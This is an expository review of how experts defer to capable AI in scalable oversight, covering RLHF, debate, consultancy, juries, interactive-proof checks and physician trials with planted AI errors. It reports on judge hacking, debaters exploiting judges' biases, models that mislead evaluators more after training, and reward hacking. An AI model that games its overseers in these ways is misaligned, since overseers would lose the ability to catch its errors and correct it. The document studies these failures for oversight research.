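# Expert Deference to Impressive AI in Scalable Oversight

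## What deference is and why oversight depends on human judgement

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task being supervised. Most of its methods end with a person, called the overseer, deciding whether an AI's output is good, perhaps with help from other AIs. These methods work only if the overseer judges the output itself rather than accepting it because the AI seems brilliant. Psychologists have long known that people tend to trust machines too readily. It is less clear how far this holds for experts, the people with training or professional experience in the task whom everyone else relies on to catch mistakes.

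### Where human judgement enters

Much of the training of a modern AI system depends on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the AI until its answers score well with the reward model. This pushes the AI towards whatever the raters tended to approve, which is good work only to the extent that they could recognise it. Lopopolo (2026), a software engineer, argues in the essay *Aligned to whom?* that AI systems write needlessly defensive code because non-experts rewarded it during training. The essay offers no data for this, but the mechanism is plausible.

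People also check AI after training. A programmer reads an agent's code before adding it to a product, and a doctor reviews a suggested diagnosis. A scientist may hand a whole analysis to an AI agent and approve the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Some of this research is about whether AI is safe, and if experts defer to the agent there, its leanings become part of the checks on AI.

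*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of ensuring safe behaviour with only limited access to the true objective. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers want the user to be happy with the office after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal can do well by pushing the mess under the rug. The user in this example can tell a clean office from a dirty one, and lacks only the time to inspect it.

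In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus on overseers' limited ability rather than their limited time. They use "scalable oversight" to mean supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach human level. A few more hours with the output may not help an overseer who is less skilled than the system. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. It treats a second problem as fundamental, which is that people give poor feedback on hard enough tasks even with perfect information and extended time.

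Using AIs to check other AIs still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide whether the AI judges are any good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the increasingly common practice of using cheap AI judges to score outputs in training and to monitor systems in use, because human oversight of every action would cost too much. These judges are less accurate than careful human oversight and usually weaker than the AI they monitor. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) documents that AI judges also have a confirmation bias of their own.

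Researchers rely on expert judgement when they test oversight techniques. Bowman and colleagues build on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching, which uses an AI that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use an oversight technique to try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. Researchers treat the experts' verdict as the best supervision available, so if the experts defer to the AI, researchers will count a failed technique as a success. Once an AI surpasses the experts too, they are in the same position as the non-experts, and no more capable group is available to grade the results.

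### Debate, consultancy and critique

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend persuasively than false ones.

In consultancy, experimenters assign one AI a single answer to argue for, and that answer is typically wrong half the time. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline, because a judge who always agrees with such a consultant does no better than chance.

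Critique gives the overseer an AI-written list of faults in the output. The overseer still has to work out which faults are real and whether any are missing.

There is also open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chose itself. This is closer to how people ordinarily use AI, and it makes deference look much better because a judge who always agrees scores exactly as well as the AI does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should therefore compare any oversight protocol with simple deference to the AI under evaluation.

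### Deference and what resembles it

Deference means adopting the AI's answer or preference in place of one's own judgement. Over-reliance is a narrower term for accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. A reviewer may distrust an AI and still approve its answer unchecked to save time.

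Researchers can measure over-reliance only on tasks with a right answer, and much expert work has none. An analyst assessing a farming programme can measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and can defend either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the usual research on over-reliance does not cover such choices. Experts can still defer to AI when making them, and the rest of the analysis may depend on what they choose. Turner (2026) observes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that such choices can change a recommendation even when all the code and calculations are correct.

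Agreement alone does not demonstrate deference, since the overseer may have reached the same answer independently. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the AI's. They can then report the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

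If someone first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and revises theirs to 55, their weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Ignoring the AI gives 0 and copying it gives 1.

A high figure can have quite different causes. Suppose a statistician approves an AI's estimate that a drug cuts deaths by 20 per cent when the data support only 10 per cent.

This could be automation bias, the tendency to take machine output as correct and neglect evidence against it. The statistician would have questioned the same estimate from a junior colleague.

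Apparent deference could be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A statistician who expected a drug to work will read a doubtful table of results generously, no matter who produced it. In oversight, the belief may be about the AI itself, in which case confirmation bias has the same effect as automation bias. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume the AI in front of them is extremely competent, because otherwise nobody would pay to have it evaluated.

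Anchoring happens when the first answer a person sees pulls their own later answer towards it, even if they have no respect for the source. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites German legal professionals whose sentencing drifted towards the result of a dice roll. The statistician who sees "20 per cent" before opening the data may estimate too high a figure in the same way.

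Or the AI may have offered an argument that the statistician followed and found convincing. This is ordinary persuasion, not a bias, and a reviewer whom no argument could move would be useless. Debate relies entirely on persuasion. Persuasion becomes dangerous when an AI can argue well for false answers. That problem and the problem of a reviewer who never read the argument need different remedies.

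A reviewer who weighed the AI's reasoning and one who skipped it leave the same signature, so the two are hard to tell apart afterwards. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software built with AI agents, points out that approval records cannot establish that anyone evaluated the alternatives independently.

### When the verdict copies the AI's

An overseer's approval is useful to the extent that the overseer approves a larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones. We can measure this with the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs flagged as wrong.

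Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right. An overseer who catches 6 of the 10 wrong ones and mistakenly flags 9 of the right ones passes 85 outputs, of which 81, or about 95 per cent, are right. An overseer who approves whatever the AI recommends has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of zero, so all 100 outputs pass and 90 per cent of them are right. This overseer's approval carries no independent information. Agreeing may still have been sensible if the AI knows more, but anyone who later treats the approval as a second opinion is counting the AI's judgement twice.

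Copying does more damage in training, where the verdict shapes the next version of the AI. If raters approve answers because they sound authoritative, training rewards the AI for sounding that way. Judge hacking means winning an overseer's approval by exploiting systematic errors in human judgement, and an AI can do it without intending to. An office robot that hides dirt under the rug, for example, has only learned which signal its designers measure. Raters can also copy an AI literally. The survey of human feedback noted in 2023 that knowledge workers were increasingly passing their work to chatbots, so a "human" label might come from another AI.

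People who defer to an AI can lose their independence even on judgement calls, where there are no wrong outputs to miss. If ten analysts study a question with the same agent and each adopts its preferences, their agreement looks like ten independent opinions but is closer to one.

People most want AI's help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgement to know whether the help is sound. Recchia and colleagues call this a potential dependency trap.

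### Two expectations about experts

Knowledge might be expected to protect people from deferring too readily to AI. Requarth concedes, before arguing the other side, that a neuroscientist reading AI comments on a grant proposal can tell when the science is wrong. In Anthropic's research on the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, domain experts succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. Lopopolo adds that expertise makes people more suspicious of AI. Lopopolo is less willing to trust it in accounting or law after seeing how often it writes poor software. This suspicion is useful, but it does not enable a software engineer to find mistakes in a set of accounts.

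The rival expectation is that knowledge does not protect people from an AI's influence, and may make them more sure of themselves. Requarth argues that spotting a wrong suggestion and noticing a change in one's own view of the problem are different skills. An AI's comments can make one weakness in a proposal seem like the important one, so a researcher may reject every fix the AI offers and still spend the afternoon on the question it raised. Requarth's best illustration is a study in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', though the agents, unlike the students, largely denied it. That study tested anchoring on a price and did not involve AI, and Requarth acknowledges that nobody had yet tracked scientists using AI in their own fields over time. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that skilled professionals also accept plausible errors when they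 have no time to check.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to. The first concerns mistakes that contradict something the expert knows, while the second concerns framing and choices between defensible options, which don't. An expert could be excellent at catching a wrong formula and still have no defence against a slanted choice of what to measure. Even catching mistakes depends on the expert knowing something that the AI does not, and the amount of such knowledge shrinks as AI improves.

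Experts can also defer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Both too much and too little deference can make a person with AI perform worse than they should, so a measure that counts only wrongly accepted answers misses the harm from too little deference.

### What each kind of experiment can identify

An experimenter who plants an error in an AI's output and counts who notices it gets a catch rate. The test needs correct outputs as well, since a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise look perfect. It also needs a group working without AI, to separate errors that the AI caused from errors people would have made anyway. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, use a neat variant in which a chatbot promotes one of two virtual index funds, and one fund is strictly better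 than the other. Nobody has a good reason to pick the worse fund, so any shift towards it is harm. (Their participants were online volunteers making investment choices, not finance professionals.)

Experimenters can measure over-reliance by planting errors, but this does not explain why it happens. They can plant only mistakes that they can recognise themselves, a limit that matters particularly for scalable oversight. Overseers who meet an error in every second case, as in consultancy, may also be more alert than they would be with an AI that is nearly always right.

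Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine by keeping the advice identical and changing only its label, "AI" or "human expert". More agreement under the AI label indicates automation bias, and less indicates algorithm aversion, a prejudice against machine advice. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* applies a version of this design with language models as the subjects. Because the wording is the same under both labels, persuasion and anchoring should affect both groups about equally and cancel out. If everyone follows the advice whatever its label, the difference is therefore zero even though the advice has a large influence. Greubel and colleagues also compare a chatbot with real human advisers, which answers a different question because the adviser changes along with the label.

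Neither design suits decisions without a right answer. For those, Herdağdelen and colleagues randomise the AI's preference. A coin flip determines which of two defensible options the agent will favor, and the participant does not know. The effect is a subtraction:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{AI favours A}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{AI favours B})$$

If 80 per cent of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it and 30 per cent do when the agent favours the alternative, the agent's preference moved the choice by 50 percentage points. Coincidental agreement cancels out because a coin flip sets the agent's preference, independently of what the analysts would have chosen alone. The design doesn't show whether anyone chose badly. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show whether people were persuaded or just went along, since their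 agent made the best honest case for its option. Using an agent that stated a preference without giving reasons would help to distinguish the two.

Varying the AI's quality comes closest to testing what happens as the gap between AI and overseer widens, which is the central question of scalable oversight. Recchia and colleagues describe work by Khan and colleagues that used debaters and consultants of different strengths. Judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate. In ordinary consultancy, the experimenters fix how often the AI is wrong, so a rise in agreement must come from the stronger AI being more convincing rather than being right more often. In open consultancy, a stronger AI is right more often, so judges who merely agree with it will appear to improve as AIs get stronger. Their accuracy means little until researchers subtract what the judges would have scored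 by agreeing every time.

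## When agreeing with a better system is rational, and what it costs

An overseer who doubts an AI's answer can still be right to accept it. If the AI is seldom wrong and the overseer often raises false alarms, most of the overseer's doubts will be mistaken. How far this justifies deference depends on the AI's accuracy, the overseer's catch rate and the overseer's false alarm rate.

### When to act on a doubt

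Let $p$ be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, $h$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Count a decision as correct when the overseer accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. Someone who accepts everything decides correctly with probability $p$. Someone who rejects every output they flag decides correctly with probability

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)h.$$

Compared with accepting everything, rejecting flagged outputs gains $(1-p)h$ in caught errors and loses $pf$ in discarded good work. It raises accuracy only if

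$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{h}{f}.$$

The left side is the odds that an output is right before anyone looks at it, and the right side is how many times more likely the overseer is to flag a wrong output than a right one. For an overseer with $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, that ratio is six, so acting on flags helps until the AI is right about 86 per cent of the time.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
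| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Right outputs flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Correct decisions if the overseer acts on flags | 810 (81%) | 885 (88.5%) |
| Correct decisions if the overseer accepts everything | 700 (70%) | 950 (95%) |

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns, but 72 per cent of the flags are justified with the weaker AI and only 24 per cent with the stronger one. Deferring fully to the stronger AI is therefore more accurate than acting on the flags, but it catches none of the 50 errors.

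The overseer in the earlier example of 100 outputs had these same rates. By this count, the checking was a net loss because it rejected nine good outputs to stop six bad ones.

People do not make this calculation naturally. *Man and machine* (2026), a review that compares human and automated decisions in court, lists the base-rate fallacy among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional magistrates. This fallacy means ignoring how common something is. An overseer who commits it will act on the same doubts whether the AI is right 70 or 95 per cent of the time.

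So far a missed error and a false alarm have counted as equally bad. If a missed error costs $k$ times as much, acting on flags pays when

$$k > \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{f}{h}.$$

At $p = 0.95$, a missed error must be over 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold rises to 16.5 at $p = 0.99$ and about 167 at $p = 0.999$. A reviewer of software that sets drug doses might accept any of these ratios, while someone checking draft emails would probably accept none. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that an AI doing alignment research inside the company is safe. It assumes a low-stakes setting where a few mistakes are acceptable, so $k$ is small.

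Even when false alarms and missed errors are equally bad, accepting every output from an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time is not quite the best policy. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, proposes modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right outputs from wrong ones from how suspicious they must be before they flag one. On the theory's standard assumptions, the same overseer could require stronger evidence and flag only 1 per cent of right outputs and about 21 per cent of wrong ones. That yields about 951 correct decisions per 1,000 outputs, compared with 950 under full deference. A better AI is a reason to require stronger evidence before flagging an output, but the overseer never has to stop flagging altogether.

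An average accuracy of 95 per cent can also hide much lower accuracy on some outputs. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outputs are routine, with 891 right, and 100 are hard, with 59 right. An overseer who acts on flags only among the hard ones makes about 969 correct decisions. This generously assumes that the overseer judges hard cases as well as routine ones. Experts may be more useful for identifying where an AI is weak than for spotting individual errors.

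The overseer can send the 125 flagged outputs for a thorough second check instead of rejecting them. That check covers an eighth of the work and can find 30 of the 50 errors.

### What accepting everything costs

It is reasonable to rely on a reliable source, as people do with train timetables, but someone has to establish that the source is reliable. An overseer cannot determine the AI's reliability, $p$, just by reading its outputs. Someone has to check a sample of them without deferring to the AI, and keep checking as the AI and its tasks change. If everyone accepts every output because $p$ was once 0.95, nobody will notice when it falls to 0.80.

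An AI's reliability may also depend on overseers checking it. Sandroni and Katz's "The Judging Game", described in Kellogg Insight's *Is it a coin flip or is it justice*, models courts in which judges want to minimise both their errors and their effort. If the judges always weigh the arguments, people with hopeless cases stay away, and the remaining cases are so evenly balanced that weighing the arguments hardly changes the verdict. The judges conclude that the effort is wasted. Once they stop, lopsided cases come in and they get many of them wrong. Similarly, an AI trained under attentive overseers could build up a record that makes their attention look unnecessary.

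Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, which is open consultancy with a judge who always agrees, to argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer over 90 per cent of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would beat the oversight protocols that pair weak judges with strong AIs, while providing no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

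$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

$p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true answer, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability when it argues for a false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs, $\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$, is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

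The overseer in the table approves 90 per cent of right outputs and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If those approval rates stand in for the judge's probabilities, the difference is $\log(0.9/0.4)$, or about 0.81, regardless of the AI's accuracy. So at $p = 0.95$, acting on flags is 6.5 percentage points less accurate than full deference but still rewards the AI more for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas full deference rewards both equally. Deference can therefore be rational for someone who only wants to use the answer, yet useless as a training signal.

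The measure has its own weakness, because experimenters obtain $p_{\text{false}}$ by instructing an AI to argue for a wrong answer, and an AI that follows such an instruction may not behave like a misaligned one.

### Why the remaining errors are convincing

The table keeps the catch rate at 0.6 for both AIs. If the stronger AI became stronger by training on overseers' approval, the catch rate has probably fallen.

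Suppose an AI makes 80 errors in 1,000 outputs, 50 of them clumsy and 30 convincing. The overseer catches 90 per cent of the clumsy errors and 10 per cent of the convincing ones, or 48 of the 80 (60 per cent). Now suppose training removes each kind of error at the same rate the overseer catches it, leaving 5 clumsy errors and 27 convincing ones. The AI's accuracy has risen from 92 to 96.8 per cent, but the overseer, whose skills have not changed, now catches only about 7 of the 32 remaining errors.

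Real training can make convincing errors more common, as well as let them through, because an approved wrong answer earns the same reward as an approved right one. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected advanced systems to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. They noted that an AI that learns from human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people say are best. Experiments have since found models that mislead human evaluators more after training.

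*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges that marked candidate answers as right or wrong. When the same answers came with a plausible explanation, the judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of those they had earlier labelled "definitely incorrect". When the explanation offered no support for the answer, they accepted only 10 per cent. Explanations written to persuade worked no better on average than ordinary ones. The effect isn't universal, since two of the strongest judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, and none of the judges were people. Still, the share of errors an overseer catches depends on how the AI presents its work as well as on the overseer's skill.

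The AI in the example now makes 32 errors where it used to make 80, so people using its answers are right to trust it more, but it is hard to know how much more. Overseers who still believe they catch 60 per cent of errors will see 7 and infer that there are about 12 in all. They will put the AI's accuracy at 98.8 per cent when it is 96.8. The estimate that was supposed to justify their deference is wrong because it relies on the same reviewing that missed the errors. They could correct it only by measuring their catch rate again after training, on current errors that someone has identified by other means.

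### Judge hacking and the theory of debate

Debate is supposed to counter convincing errors by having a second AI expose them, but whether this works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell point out that once developers choose a judge, the debaters learn either to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge who is shown a bias in their reasoning corrects it and reaches better verdicts than they could alone. A judge with too much confirmation bias accepts misleading evidence and rejects the rebuttal, so a debater's best strategy may be malicious. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but they call this an intuition and note that the threshold could vary widely between questions.

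Knowing the subject may not put an expert above that threshold. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They think the ability to evaluate arguments may be separate from knowledge, and may carry over to new fields better than knowledge does.

The two debaters are equally capable and disagree, so a judge cannot choose between them by deferring to the more capable system, but can still defer to whichever sounds more impressive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 online participants, who each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an opening claim designed to anchor the reader. The tricks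 moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped both debaters who were right and debaters who were wrong.

That result probably overstates what an arbitrary trick would do, because the experimenters kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also found no significant effect for any single trick, and never let both sides use one. Trained debaters would both learn the tricks, so the effects might cancel out, but a trick that works better for false claims than for true ones would remain a danger.

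Mathematical work on debate has to assume something about such errors. The usual approach treats the human as an oracle, which the protocol can consult on small questions while the AIs argue over how the answers fit together. Asking enough questions averages out random mistakes, but if people are systematically wrong about a kind of question, asking again or asking more people produces the same wrong answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and nobody knows which ones.

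This assumption is not entirely safe, because it doesn't specify which questions to count. Suppose people are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet. Debaters trained to win may steer every argument towards strange questions that people don't ordinarily meet, and people could be wrong about most of these. The judge would then be wrong in most debates despite an excellent record everywhere else. The same objection applies to experts, because their records come from ordinary professional work.

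UK AISI suggests designing debate to allow for human errors. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overrule the human's answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors in the worst places. This result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is less clear what happens with realistic ones. Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also hard because, as came up in the discussion under the post, many of the questions have no known answer to check people against. Teams of experts with more time can supply better answers to some of them. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful for the work at hand and then lower it a little, but they would then be setting the safety margin by what is convenient.

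Judge hacking also worries people who train AIs by debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate with a weaker AI as judge made an AI less likely to score well without doing its task properly. Even so, they think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Pointing out mistakes or exploiting a judge's blind spots seems to be much easier for debaters than convincing the judge of a true solution.

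### Whether a jury would help

Irving and Askell suggest that several judges might compensate for one another's exploitable blind spots. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes among people who err independently. If 101 jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Adding jurors therefore helps only when each is right more than half the time. If a debater can push every juror even slightly below 50 per cent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

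The independence matters as much as the skill. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives the variance of a panel's error when $K$ judges each err with probability $\epsilon$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

With $\rho = 0$, nine judges cut the variance to a ninth of a single judge's. With $\rho = 0.5$, they reduce it only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and a hundred judges reduce it only as much as just under two. In the study, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

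Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued for diverse juries in a 2026 paper on judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that judges with different weaknesses might prevent this. For example, an argument that exploits a habit of thought common in cardiology can win all five votes on a jury of cardiologists. If the jury is instead a cardiologist, a statistician, a pharmacist, a nurse and an epidemiologist, the debater has to exploit a weakness that at least three of them share to win a majority.

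Juries have weaknesses such as anchoring, which affects people in every profession, and training debaters against a jury will favor arguments that exploit them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial that a jury hold up against the worst claim a debater could find. Carro and colleagues have tried juries, but their debaters argued for fixed, assigned claims, so this tested only the average case.

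Jurors who all defer to the same AI lose the benefit of having many votes, like the ten analysts who adopted one agent's preferences. The jurors' errors are identical ($\rho = 1$), so votes after the first add nothing. Asking each juror for a verdict before showing them the AI's would keep their errors at least partly independent.

### Deliberation as an interactive proof

An overseer who could verify an AI's claims without being persuaded of them would need neither a jury nor an estimate of the AI's accuracy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what this would require. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test the claims of an all-powerful prover by asking questions whose answers the verifier can check. In the paper, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who has limited time and makes mistakes.

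In one example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failure ends the review. Only passed checks count in the AI's favour, so its eloquence doesn't affect the result.

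The analysis needs two error bounds for each round. The first, $q$, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If the schedule has a clash and the list has 100 requirements, a random draw finds it at least 1 time in 100, so $q = 0.99$. The other bound, $c$, is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only if the person makes no slip and the check exposes the fault, so it passes a round with probability at most

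$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$ after each passed check. To keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below $\delta$, the organiser accepts only when the score reaches $1/\delta$. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds against any AI strategy, including one that adapts to earlier questions. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of $c$ and the probability that the AI gives an adequate answer.

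More rounds therefore protect against false claims but give true ones more chances to fail. With 100 requirements, $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. With an error rate of one in ten, a schedule that meets every requirement has almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all. The organiser would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

A better checking method can let fewer false claims through for the same effort. To verify that an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can redo the multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones. The shortcut catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person redoes the whole calculation correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, so up to 6.2 per cent of false claims could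 get through. With the same total effort, five rounds of the shortcut reduce this to 3.3 per cent and still accept at least 91 per cent of true claims. These figures depend on how hard each task is for people, which Zhang and colleagues had to guess. If the full calculation is half as demanding as they assumed, redoing it also meets their targets.

Even this review is less accurate than full deference when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time. If we take the guaranteed figures at face value, five shortcut checks on each of 1,000 products would give about 914 correct decisions, compared with 950 for accepting everything. But the checks would let through fewer than 2 of the 50 errors on average, and a missed error would need to be only about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm for them to be worthwhile. The bound on false acceptance also holds if the AI is dishonest or its accuracy is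 unknown.

Judge hacking can return through $c$. The bound has to hold whatever the AI says, including when its answers are accurate but arranged to make the comparison difficult. An average success rate across experiment participants would not establish that. Nobody has measured $c$ for people doing such reviews, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

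The AI can also influence which questions the reviewer asks, as Requarth's AI comments drew a researcher towards one weakness in a proposal. Reviewers can follow such leads if they keep a fixed proportion of random checks, but only the random checks come with a guarantee. If one round in five is random, the schedule needs 1,663 passed checks. The method also requires claims that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't work for choices such as whether to measure a farming programme by yield per hectare or by cost.

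Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a weaker AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Sonnet 4.6, with no prescribed checks and no acceptance threshold. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 101 of 151 right answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones unchanged. If every other answer counts as flagged, rejecting the flagged answers gives 141 correct decisions, compared with 151 for accepting every answer. On a much harder exam, Haiku accepted 25 per cent of the right answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones.

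## Experiments in which professionals receive wrong AI advice

Whether an overseer should act on a doubt depends on the catch rate, which so far has been an assumption. Experimenters can study it by knowingly giving professionals wrong AI advice. Most of these trials are in medicine, where a biopsy or an agreed diagnosis establishes the right answer.

### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources.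 Half of them, chosen at random, got sound recommendations for all six patients. For the other half, the experimenters inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the errors. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with planted errors 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with planted errors, and the adjusted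 difference was 18.3 percentage points.

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those patients, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points on the full marking scheme and 37 points on the first-choice diagnosis. These physicians had recently taken a course on evaluating AI output, and they were free to ignore the AI. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than it would in most studies because the experimenters inserted the errors themselves. A current model's own errors could be easier or harder to spot.

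The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the control group got from correct advice. Physicians working alone might have scored 80 per cent, which would mean the wrong advice lowered their scores, or 73 per cent, which would mean they only missed the help that correct advice would have given them. The trial establishes that the quality of these physicians' diagnoses depended heavily on whether the AI was right. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.

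### The same mistake from a colleague or a machine

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a plausible but false diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may well adopt it too. If so, the trial measured how physicians respond to misinformation, and the fact that it came from a machine made little difference.

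The remedy depends on whether this objection is right. If experts trust advice more because it comes from a machine, reminding them how often machines are wrong might help. If any wrong suggestion would sway them as much, a reminder about AI will do little, and it would make more sense to change when they see the suggestion or what they must do before accepting it. An experiment that varies only the stated source of the advice can separate these explanations.

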